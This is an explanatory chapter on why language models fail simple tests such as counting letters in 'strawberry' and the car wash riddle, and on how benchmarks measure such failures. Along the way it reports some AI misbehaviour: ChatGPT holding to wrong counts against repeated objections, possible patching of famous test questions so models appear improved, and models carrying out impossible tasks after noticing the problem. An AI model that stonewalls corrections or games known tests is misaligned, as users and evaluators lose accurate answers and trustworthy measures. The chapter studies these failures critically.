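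A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. One cause is that the test also requires another skill. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether models were sensitive to grammar. Models often did worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The question also tested whether a model could make a judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill. Another cause is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With few internal steps, it ranked "jars" above "glow sticks". With more steps and the same weights, it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Competing processes inside a network can also cause failures.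 A small network trained on a form of arithmetic may already contain a general method and still give wrong answers because memorized answers interfere with it.

Testing people and machines under different conditions produces false contrasts between them. In one study, people did better than language models on long sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of whether it is fair to overlook slips when judging human competence but demand near-perfect scores from a model.

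This distinction can be used to excuse any failure, since a defender can always suppose that some better prompt exists. But some failures do show a missing ability. Firestone's example is a person who speaks only English and can't understand Mandarin. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is a harder case. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases, but never the grammar. Since he didn't need to speak in order to sign, his failure made it more reasonable to think that the ability was missing.

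The same procedure works for a model that fails a question. Someone can reword the question, allow more time for reasoning, give a few examples, and run it often enough for the rule of three to give a useful bound. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single test, whether passed or failed, does not settle whether a capacity exists. A series of failures under steadily better conditions can still make it very probable that the capacity is absent, and no one has stronger evidence than that about Nim. How much testing to do depends on the purpose. A person choosing office software cares mainly about performance with the prompts that staff will type, and may fairly count a failure that an expert could have avoided. Someone who needs to know whether a model could help with a dangerous task has to care about competence, and should find little reassurance in one refusal or one botched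 answer.

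## Letter-counting errors

Since 2024, users and researchers have asked language models many letter-counting questions, varying the word, the letter, the spelling and the time allowed for working. Readers can therefore compare the famous screenshots with measured failure rates, which is rarely possible for a viral example.

### From "strawberry" to "cranberry"

The word "strawberry" contains three r's, but in 2024 many chatbots said it had two. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gathered examples in late August, when the joke about the miscount was spreading alongside reports about an OpenAI project called Strawberry. Another Language Log post, *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), quotes a November satire in which OpenAI calls an emergency meeting about the missing r.

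In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. The same day, a user asked ChatGPT how many b's there are in "blueberry". It answered three instead of two, and stuck to that answer through several rounds of argument. Other people reproduced the error, but not every time. GPT-5 used a router, a program that sends each question to either a reasoning model or a smaller, faster one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the router had been broken.

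That December, Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT, now running GPT-5.2, answered two, while six other assistants answered three. On April 28, 2026, OpenAI published its "at long last" post, in which it also announced that ChatGPT could handle the car wash question. Within hours, one user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found a single r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's reporter tried the same word with GPT-5.5 and got two.

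Other companies had the same trouble. By early June, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, had become known for claiming that the word "Google" contains p's. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* covered the error, and TechRound added that the feature had spelled "journalism" as "j o u r n a d i s m". Google replied that counting within words was a known challenge.

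### How a word becomes tokens

Most reports of these errors attribute them to tokenization. Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a list of whole words could never be complete because people keep coining new ones. Developers therefore mostly use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until the list of units is long enough. As a result, common strings of letters become single tokens.

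*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, has a list of about 200,000 tokens. "Measurement" is one token and "girlfriend" is two. Predicting tokens instead of letters saves a great deal of computation. The model writes "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in six predictions instead of 25.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replaces each piece with its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model then looks up a long row of values it learned for that number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece has two r's, so the model has to learn that from its training text, for instance from places where somebody spells a word out. It has to do so repeatedly, because capitals, spaces and punctuation change how the tokenizer splits a word. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026),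 in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, found 22 different tokens in a short list of variants of "strawberry", and eleven versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary.

| Text | Tokens | r's in each token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry (GPT-4) | str, aw, berry | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 |
| strawberry (OpenAI's online tokenizer, December 2025) | st, raw, berry | 0 + 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 'STRAWBERRY (GPT-4) | 'S, TR, AW, B, ERRY | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 | 3 |

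Gülen offers a popular version of the explanation, in which the model counts the tokens that contain an r instead of the r's themselves. Two of the three tokens in "strawberry" contain an r, so the model's answer is two. This can't explain why ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", because at most two tokens can contain a b, however the word is split.

### Testing the explanation

The totals in the table are all 3 because letter counts add up. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states this as a formal proposition: if a word consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, then

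number of r's in the word = (r's in z₁) + (r's in z₂) + … + (r's in zₙ)

The list of tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up. For 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 5.2 million small numbers, which is not much for a network with billions of weights. Tokenization therefore need not destroy the information. Boman reports no experiments, however, and the proof doesn't show that any model has learned such a table. (Conde and colleagues do the same sum with the pieces "str", "raw" and "berry", and give them one, one and two r's. That makes four. Miscounting is not confined to machines.)

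Their experiment does show that a model can learn much of the table. They asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25 percent wrong. After they trained it further on a separate set of 7,790 words with the right counts, it got 0.74 percent of the original words wrong. The tokenizer stayed the same, so most of the original errors came from something the model had not learned rather than from a limit imposed by tokens.

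If tokenization were the main cause, one might expect errors to depend on how a word is split. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this by drawing 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and turning them into four kinds of question: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a letter first and last appears. Seven models had to answer with only a number. When counting a given letter, as in the "strawberry" question, they averaged 77 percent accuracy, ranging from 62 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 89 percent for GPT-4o. They did much worse at finding a letter's position, averaging 44 percent for the first occurrence and 32 percent for the last.

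Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers were correlated with several properties of the word. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that models did worse as the property increased. For counting a given letter, they found:

| Property of the word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length in characters | −0.21 | −0.10 |
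| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of times the letter appeared in the word mattered most, with more errors at higher counts, which helps explain why "strawberry", with three r's, became the famous case. But the correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness. The number of tokens hardly mattered. Tokenization did matter for questions about position, where GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

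These models are now old, dating from 2024 or earlier. All seven read tokens, so the study can compare words that a tokenizer splits in different ways, but it can't show how well a model would count if it read letters.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in October 2026. When the models had to give the length of a word without a reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 98 percent for words of one token to 46 percent for words of six or more. Larni and colleagues attribute the drop to tokenization, but words with more tokens are usually longer, and this comparison does not hold length constant. For most tasks, *SyntaxBench* also compared English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into more and shorter tokens. Only 25 of these 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and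 the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Having many tokens therefore can't be the main problem. The main problem may be long tokens, which would agree with what Uzan and Pinter found about position.

Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on identical data and gave one model in each pair extra input values that encode the spelling of every token. In their largest pair, with under a billion weights, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. Direct access to spelling helps, at least at that size, but the better model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so missing spelling information does not explain all of the errors.

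### Where small models lose the count

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for that missing step inside twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They wrote 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common, and took each model's most probable next token as its answer. The models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, or around 40 percent if they had been trained to follow instructions. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models almost always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

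A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a row of values for every token. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the letter count from these values, and tested it on words it had not seen. In most layers, the probe was right more than 80 percent of the time at the word's last token, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. The probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers shifted probability away from the correct count and toward the model's default answer. In one Qwen model, the final layer made the default answer about 30 percent more probable.

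Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses. The result is still evidence against the idea that these models lack the information altogether, and it is a clear example of the gap between competence and performance. However, nobody has shown that the same thing happens in models hundreds of times larger.

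The habit of answering 1 may also have raised some of the older scores, since that answer is right for every word in which the letter occurs once. This may be why Mistral-7B, the weakest model overall in Uzan and Pinter's study, still got 72 percent on letter counting, and why its errors depended more on the true count than any other model's did.

### Asking hundreds of times

When the "blueberry" exchange spread, many commenters said that language models fundamentally can't count letters. A programmer tested this by asking ten models from four companies the "strawberry" question 100 times each, with no extra instructions. Nine models were right every time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes said two and sometimes four.

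Each model then answered the "blueberry" question 274 times. Most models again got every answer right, including some that did no separate reasoning first. GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of GPT-5, was mostly wrong. Some of its right answers began with "three" and changed to "two" as it listed the letters. The programmer got the same poor results by calling that model directly through OpenAI's interface, so the broken router could not have been the cause.

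A screenshot of GPT-5 miscounting the b's in "blueberry" could come from a model that fails 1 percent of the time or 90 percent of the time. The repeated test shows that this failure was typical of one model and rare or absent in most others. By the rule of three, 274 right answers in a row put a model's failure rate on that question below about 1.1 percent. The test also refutes the commenters' claim, because all ten models read tokens and most of them could count the b's. However, it measures reliability on only two questions, and the results for GPT-5 Chat show that performance on one can reveal little about performance on the other.

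### Patching

One explanation for that contrast is patching, or removing a known failure with training or rules aimed at that case, without fixing its general cause. By then, "strawberry" had been famous for a year, unlike "blueberry".

The best-documented patch was a written rule in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's text. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) quotes a line telling Claude to count words, letters and characters step by step, "by assigning a number to each". It describes such lines as hot fixes for well-known trick questions. This rule was fairly broad, since the same procedure works for any word. A month later, *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) reported that Claude 4 still got "strawberry" right even though the rule had been removed from its prompt, and concluded that training had almost certainly made the rule unnecessary.

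There is less direct evidence that companies trained models on the answer for "strawberry" alone. Rabe and colleagues cite screenshots from January 2026 as signs of this. They also show leading models failing on altered questions in November 2025, when the same models answered the original correctly. Gemini, for example, miscounted when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. They say that such failures were not hard to find and that the examples shown are a selection from a few attempts, so readers know at least roughly how many attempts were made. After the April 2026 post, 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported a suspicion that OpenAI had hardcoded the answer, and noted that ChatGPT repeatedly counted one r in "cranberry".

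A model could also have learned the answer without anyone intending it. Thousands of web pages now discuss the r's in "strawberry", and most give the right number. A model trained on recent text may remember that number rather than count the letters.

The improvement did not last, whatever its cause. GPT-5 Chat was right 100 times out of 100 in August 2025, but four months later Gülen got a wrong answer from GPT-5.2. An undated poll of six models, Opper's *How many R's are in strawberry?*, records 2 as GPT-5.2's answer, although the model's explanation counts three r's, so it may have chosen the wrong option after counting correctly. In a second undated poll, Opper's *How many R's are in Strawberry?*, GPT-5.2's successor, GPT-5.4, answered three. These testers used different interfaces and possibly different modes, which may explain some of the variation in results.

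When a model stops failing on a well-known example, that is weak evidence of general improvement, because a patch for that example alone would have the same effect. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a new model gets 95 percent of all letter counts right, or that it gets 60 percent right and has memorized the answer for "strawberry". A right answer on "strawberry" is 95 percent likely in the first case and certain in the second, so it is almost no help in deciding between them. If the reader then picks a new word at random and the model gets it wrong, that favors memorization by 8 to 1 (40 percent against 5 percent). If the model instead gets ten new words right, that favors general improvement by about 99 to 1.

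"Cranberry" reached the public because ChatGPT got it wrong, so it was not a random choice. If users collectively tried twenty words, they had a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error even with the better model, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 8 to about 1.6. The contrast between the two berry words is suggestive, but a list of fifty words chosen in advance would have been much better evidence.

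Training aimed at a known failure can also produce a broader skill. When Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's, its error rate for the letter m fell from 11.8 to 1.6 percent, though it had seen no examples with m. Its error rate for the letter a barely changed, from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. A tester who checked only one of these two letters would have overestimated or underestimated how broadly the training worked, depending on the letter.

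### Whether the question is fair

Defenders of AI often answer these screenshots by saying that models don't see letters. As an account of why the task is harder for a model than for a child, this is partly right. It also gives a good reason not to infer from "blueberry" that a model must be bad at chemistry. But it goes too far when it implies that models can't do the task, since most of the ten models in the repeated test could. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, also doubts that unfamiliar tokens are to blame, because "strawberry" is a common word and models have met its pieces very often. (The same article says that most models of 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. Uzan and Pinter's results for ordinary words were considerably better than that.)

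The programmer who ran the repeated test accepted that the question is adversarial, but called it fair for a product that its maker advertises as having PhD-level ability. The user whose "blueberry" exchange spread most widely similarly complained that companies can't profit from the hype and then blame customers for believing it. Both have a point about the advertising. One wrong answer refutes a promise of expert performance on everything, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 does the work that people with PhDs are paid for.

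Companies can also avoid the problem by having the chatbot run a short program instead of counting letters itself. Larni and colleagues recommend this for their hardest task, which asks for the characters between two given positions in a text of a few hundred words. The best model they tested succeeded 6.75 percent of the time. The largest had about 32 billion weights, so these scores don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

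A viral example from September 2026 appeared to show GPT-6 miscounting letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It spelled the word correctly aloud but answered three instead of four, and it did not change its answer however often Husk objected. It also said it was running on GPT-6. But an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could hand questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. When Husk asked why a user's repeated objections didn't trigger the handover, the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

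## The car wash question and other simple riddles

Language models receive tokens instead of letters, which can explain their mistakes in counting letters but not their mistakes on a riddle that spread in February 2026. On February 15, a user of the social network Mastodon who posts as Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 943 comments.

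### Two readings of one answer

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that skeptics took the answer as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while enthusiasts blamed the people asking. One skeptic wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," and one enthusiast called the question a "stupid and unclear example".

The complaint about clarity has some basis. The question leaves out where the car is, so a reader could imagine that it is already at the car wash. Some reported AI failures do come from faulty questions. In 2025 researchers reported that reasoning models could not solve a river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs with a boat of that size.

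In Jo's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 tries when asked about a car wash 100 meters away. It recommended driving in 6 of 20 tries after Jo added a profile of the user, Sarah, who was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Stating where the car was helped a little, so the missing location can't be the main reason for this model's failure.

The skeptics also conclude too much from these failures. Four screenshots don't show whether these chatbots always fail this question, and even a model that always fails it may do well on others.

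### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Four days after the post, the company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice, with no other instructions. In a single call to each model, 11 chose driving and 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then called every model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten calls | Number of models | Examples |
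|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5 |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar |

A single call to a model could mislead in either direction. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single call and then wrong on all ten repeats, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call and then right on six of ten repeats. An enthusiast who posted Sonar's first answer, or a skeptic who posted GLM-4.7's, would have shown the model's less common answer. Across all 53 models, though, the share of right answers was nearly the same on the single calls (11 of 53, or 21 percent) as on the repeats (106 of 530, or 20 percent).

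Even a perfect score on ten calls doesn't rule out fairly frequent errors, because a model that fails 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of getting all ten right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't answer correctly, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that never gave the correct answer, but Jo later got it to answer correctly every time by changing the instructions. Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to those 33 models is therefore too strong.

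To find out whether people would do better, Opper worked with Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback. Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5 percent chose to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the table shows they beat 46, since seven models scored 8 or 10. About 2,850 people answered wrongly, so someone could easily have collected examples of human failure too. Nobody asked the same person ten times, so the survey can't show whether some people always miss the point or many people miss it occasionally. The error was clearly habitual for the 33 models that gave no right answers.

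IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically smaller or had their "thinking" switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok-4.1 scored 8 out of 10 with reasoning on and 0 with it off. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2 and Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, scored 10.

Opper has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a gateway to many models, which Wunderlich used to run the test, and tools for adding context to prompts, which the article recommends as a remedy. Readers can download the full data, so this interest is no great reason to doubt the counts. The article's suggestion that models which fail this question may also fail at "actual business logic" deserves more caution, both because of Opper's interest and because one riddle can't measure that.

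Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that the riddle would no longer work because it had "been learned". She was too optimistic, at least about models in general. In *I want to wash my car*, Opper's later poll of 50 models, 37 chose walking, the wrong answer. When OpenAI announced in April that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", 9to5Google found that it now answered the car wash question correctly too, although TechRadar wrote the same day that the question still exposed gaps. A new success on such a famous question may come from patching.

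Even a single model can supply an example for each side. GPT-5.4 chose driving in Opper's *I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50m away*, but walking in Opper's *Je doit laver ma voiture. La station est a 50 m*, which asks much the same thing in French. One answer to each question isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from the language or from chance.

### How distance affects the answer

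A right answer can also mislead. On the single call, Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the repeats, it gave the same argument but recommended walking. In another version of Opper's *I want to wash my car*, the car wash was 8,500 meters away and 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Amazon's Nova models answered correctly, but their explanation was that this was too far to walk, which doesn't show that they had accounted for the need to bring the car.

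Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, developed ways to separate right answers of this kind from ones that depend on the car. They call the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash a hidden constraint. They began with seven open-weight models, for which researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer, and computed a score for each question:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

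The score is positive when the model favors walking and negative when it favors driving. Li and colleagues varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash scores would be negative and the same at every distance.

None of the seven models behaved like this. Their preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, both at the car wash and at the coffee shop. The two curves had nearly the same shape, but the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore responded to the hidden constraint, but treated it as one consideration to weigh against the short distance. Six of them preferred walking when the car wash was near and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

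The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving at every distance. Its scores still varied with distance, so this is weak evidence that it understood the problem. It was right because its preference for walking was already weak. For coffee 10 meters away, its score was 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as probable as driving (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5). The car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average. A drop of that size would take the 0.9 to about −1.6, making driving about five times as probable as walking. In Opper's test, which used different wording and let the models explain themselves, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten calls.

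### Testing with and without the hidden constraint

Many commercial models return only text, so Li and colleagues also built CORE-100, a test that needs no probabilities. It has 100 everyday situations, each in two main versions. A hidden constraint applies in the "active" version, and a small edit takes it away in the "removed" version. In one situation, the constraint is that a couch is too heavy to carry, and changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice. Similarly, someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk.

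Five people judged every version before any model saw it, and a situation stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed on the best action. Ten models then chose between two actions, seven times for each version. One action is the cautious option, such as driving, which is right when the constraint applies. The other is the shortcut, such as walking. Li and colleagues define

- p_A: how often the model chooses the cautious option in the active version, where it is right
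- p_R: how often the model chooses the cautious option in the removed version, where it is wrong
- S = p_A − p_R, the model's selectivity

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every active question right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always takes the shortcut also scores 0. Only a model whose choice changes with the constraint can reach 1.

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92 percent of the time when that option was right and 31 percent of the time when it was wrong, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87. GPT-5.4 would have scored 92 percent on an ordinary test with only active questions, but its accuracy was 80.5 percent with both versions counted equally.

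| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(Mismatches of 0.01 come from rounding.)

All ten models scored higher on the active questions alone than on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the active questions, with no errors, but fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 situations, it usually chose the cautious option in both versions. A general preference for caution could therefore partly explain both its perfect score on the active questions and its ten out of ten in Opper's test.

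Such a preference can be reasonable. Driving 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to a car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip, so someone choosing an assistant might prefer a cautious one. But a reader needs both versions to tell whether a model noticed the constraint. The human score is also somewhat inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings were used to choose which situations stayed in the test.

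The original weakness remained in July 2026, when Li and colleagues tested the ten commercial models. When an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at a car wash, the models chose the right action 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose it 47 percent of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models correctly chose driving 46 percent of the time on average. The viral example reflected a real and fairly specific weakness, but the four original screenshots could not have shown how specific it was.

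Automatic grading can hide the difference between a model that notices a hidden constraint and one that always assumes it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers using notes that described the constraint from the active version of the question. GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed version, where the constraint no longer applied. When the notes contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the same sample.

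Altered versions of classic puzzles are an older way to test whether a model responds to what a question requires. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father has just died, but a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "he's my son". The surgeon is his mother. If an altered version says that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that relies on the original may still answer "his mother". *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a river crossing in which the farmer's boat has three secure compartments, so the wolf, the goat and the cabbage can all cross at once. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles and found that they were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used 30 other riddles. One asks how a cowboy can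 ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday (his horse is called Sunday). In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. Nine models, with their reasoning modes off, got 84.9 percent of the originals and 50.7 percent of the altered riddles right, while 100 people got 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered riddles right. Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8 to 30.1 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 97.8 to 91.1. Models that could recite more of the original riddles from memory did better on the originals, but the better a model remembered a particular riddle, the worse it did on the altered version.

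### The same model at 0 and 100 percent

Jo tested how additional instructions from a company or user might affect a model's answer, which Opper's test and the paired questions don't show. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered the car wash question correctly, although every chatbot Jo tried got it wrong. InterviewMate ran on a language model with a long system prompt. To find out which part of the prompt helped, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

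| Instructions | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert advisor | 0 of 20 |
| Advisor, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Advisor, plus four reasoning steps | 17 of 20 |
| Advisor, reasoning steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The four steps come from STAR, a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo thinks the task step made the difference. The model described the task as being about the car in all 17 right answers, for example as getting the car to the car wash, and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written down the purpose of the trip, it is much more likely to go on to recommend driving.

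Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive". Nearly every response discussed both, so the program gave all the conditions a score of zero. Jo replaced it with one that looked for recommendations.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed without any instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. That is a leading question, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found the mistake alone. But together with the results for the reasoning steps, it is good evidence that the model had the knowledge it needed and often failed to use it.

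The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt containing the reasoning steps, the model was right 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the same steps into InterviewMate's current prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one response the model wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many ways, and Jo didn't remove the suspect instructions one at a time. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it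 can't show how much the steps helped that model.

A screenshot of a chatbot rarely shows the system prompt. Two people could ask the same model the same question through different products and both report their results honestly, even if one got the right answer nearly every time and the other almost never did.

Jo's experiments also lack a version of the question in which walking is right. A prompt that makes a model say "drive" more often might make it say so even when the user only wants a gift card. Li and colleagues checked for this with other prompts, trying three on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When told to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the active questions but chose the cautious option more often when no constraint applied. A further prompt, which told models to imagine that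 the most important thing in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 while barely changing its score on the active questions. Li and colleagues did not test Jo's steps, so these results don't show that Jo's steps would have the same side effect.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

The car wash question became famous because chatbots got it wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such failures on a large scale. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, along with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 meters under water, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model must point out the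 problem and not produce a plan that ignores it.

Wu and colleagues had language models write questions that each contained a trap, then gave each question to a strong reasoning model. If that model failed and the question sounded natural, the question could go into the benchmark. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. Of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8 percent of the traps. Eight avoided fewer than 30 percent, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, avoided 8.8 percent.

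Wu and colleagues designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses "rather than estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use", so the best score does not show that even the best AI fails at common sense almost half the time. As with a single selected example, the selection hides how often the model fails. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of ordinary requests. A program that tries 100,000 such requests and keeps only the failures will produce a test of about 1,000 items, all of which the model has failed.

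SaliTrap is more useful for comparing models on the same hard items, although the selection may affect the ranking too. If one model fails a question, others with similar weaknesses are likely to fail it as well, and Wu and colleagues found that many of the weaker open-weight models failed on largely the same items. The benchmark can also show what makes a trap harder to notice. Models avoided the trap less often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, across all four kinds of trap.

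Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the same facts in other ways. When the prompt revealed the trap, the models answered correctly in more than 90 percent of these cases, which is not very surprising. But the rate was also above 90 percent for all four models when the researchers asked only about the underlying fact, without the task and its numbers.

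Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from suppressed knowledge rather than missing knowledge. The evidence supports this for the cases they re-asked, where the models had already shown some awareness of the problem, but is much weaker for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the trap but still complied on 13.2 percent of the items. On 41.1 percent, which Wu and colleagues did not re-ask, it carried out the impossible task without objection.

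They also found that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible helped both models they tried it on avoid more traps. But every item in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model can't lose points for becoming too suspicious. A paired version would also include someone who wants to carry the water in a jug, and would count an objection from the model as an error.

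## Fabricated facts and citations

A model can solve the car wash question by considering what the trip is for, but reasoning can't supply a stranger's birthday or the page on which a court's opinion begins. A model that lacks such a fact can only admit this, look the fact up or guess. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact.

### Why models guess

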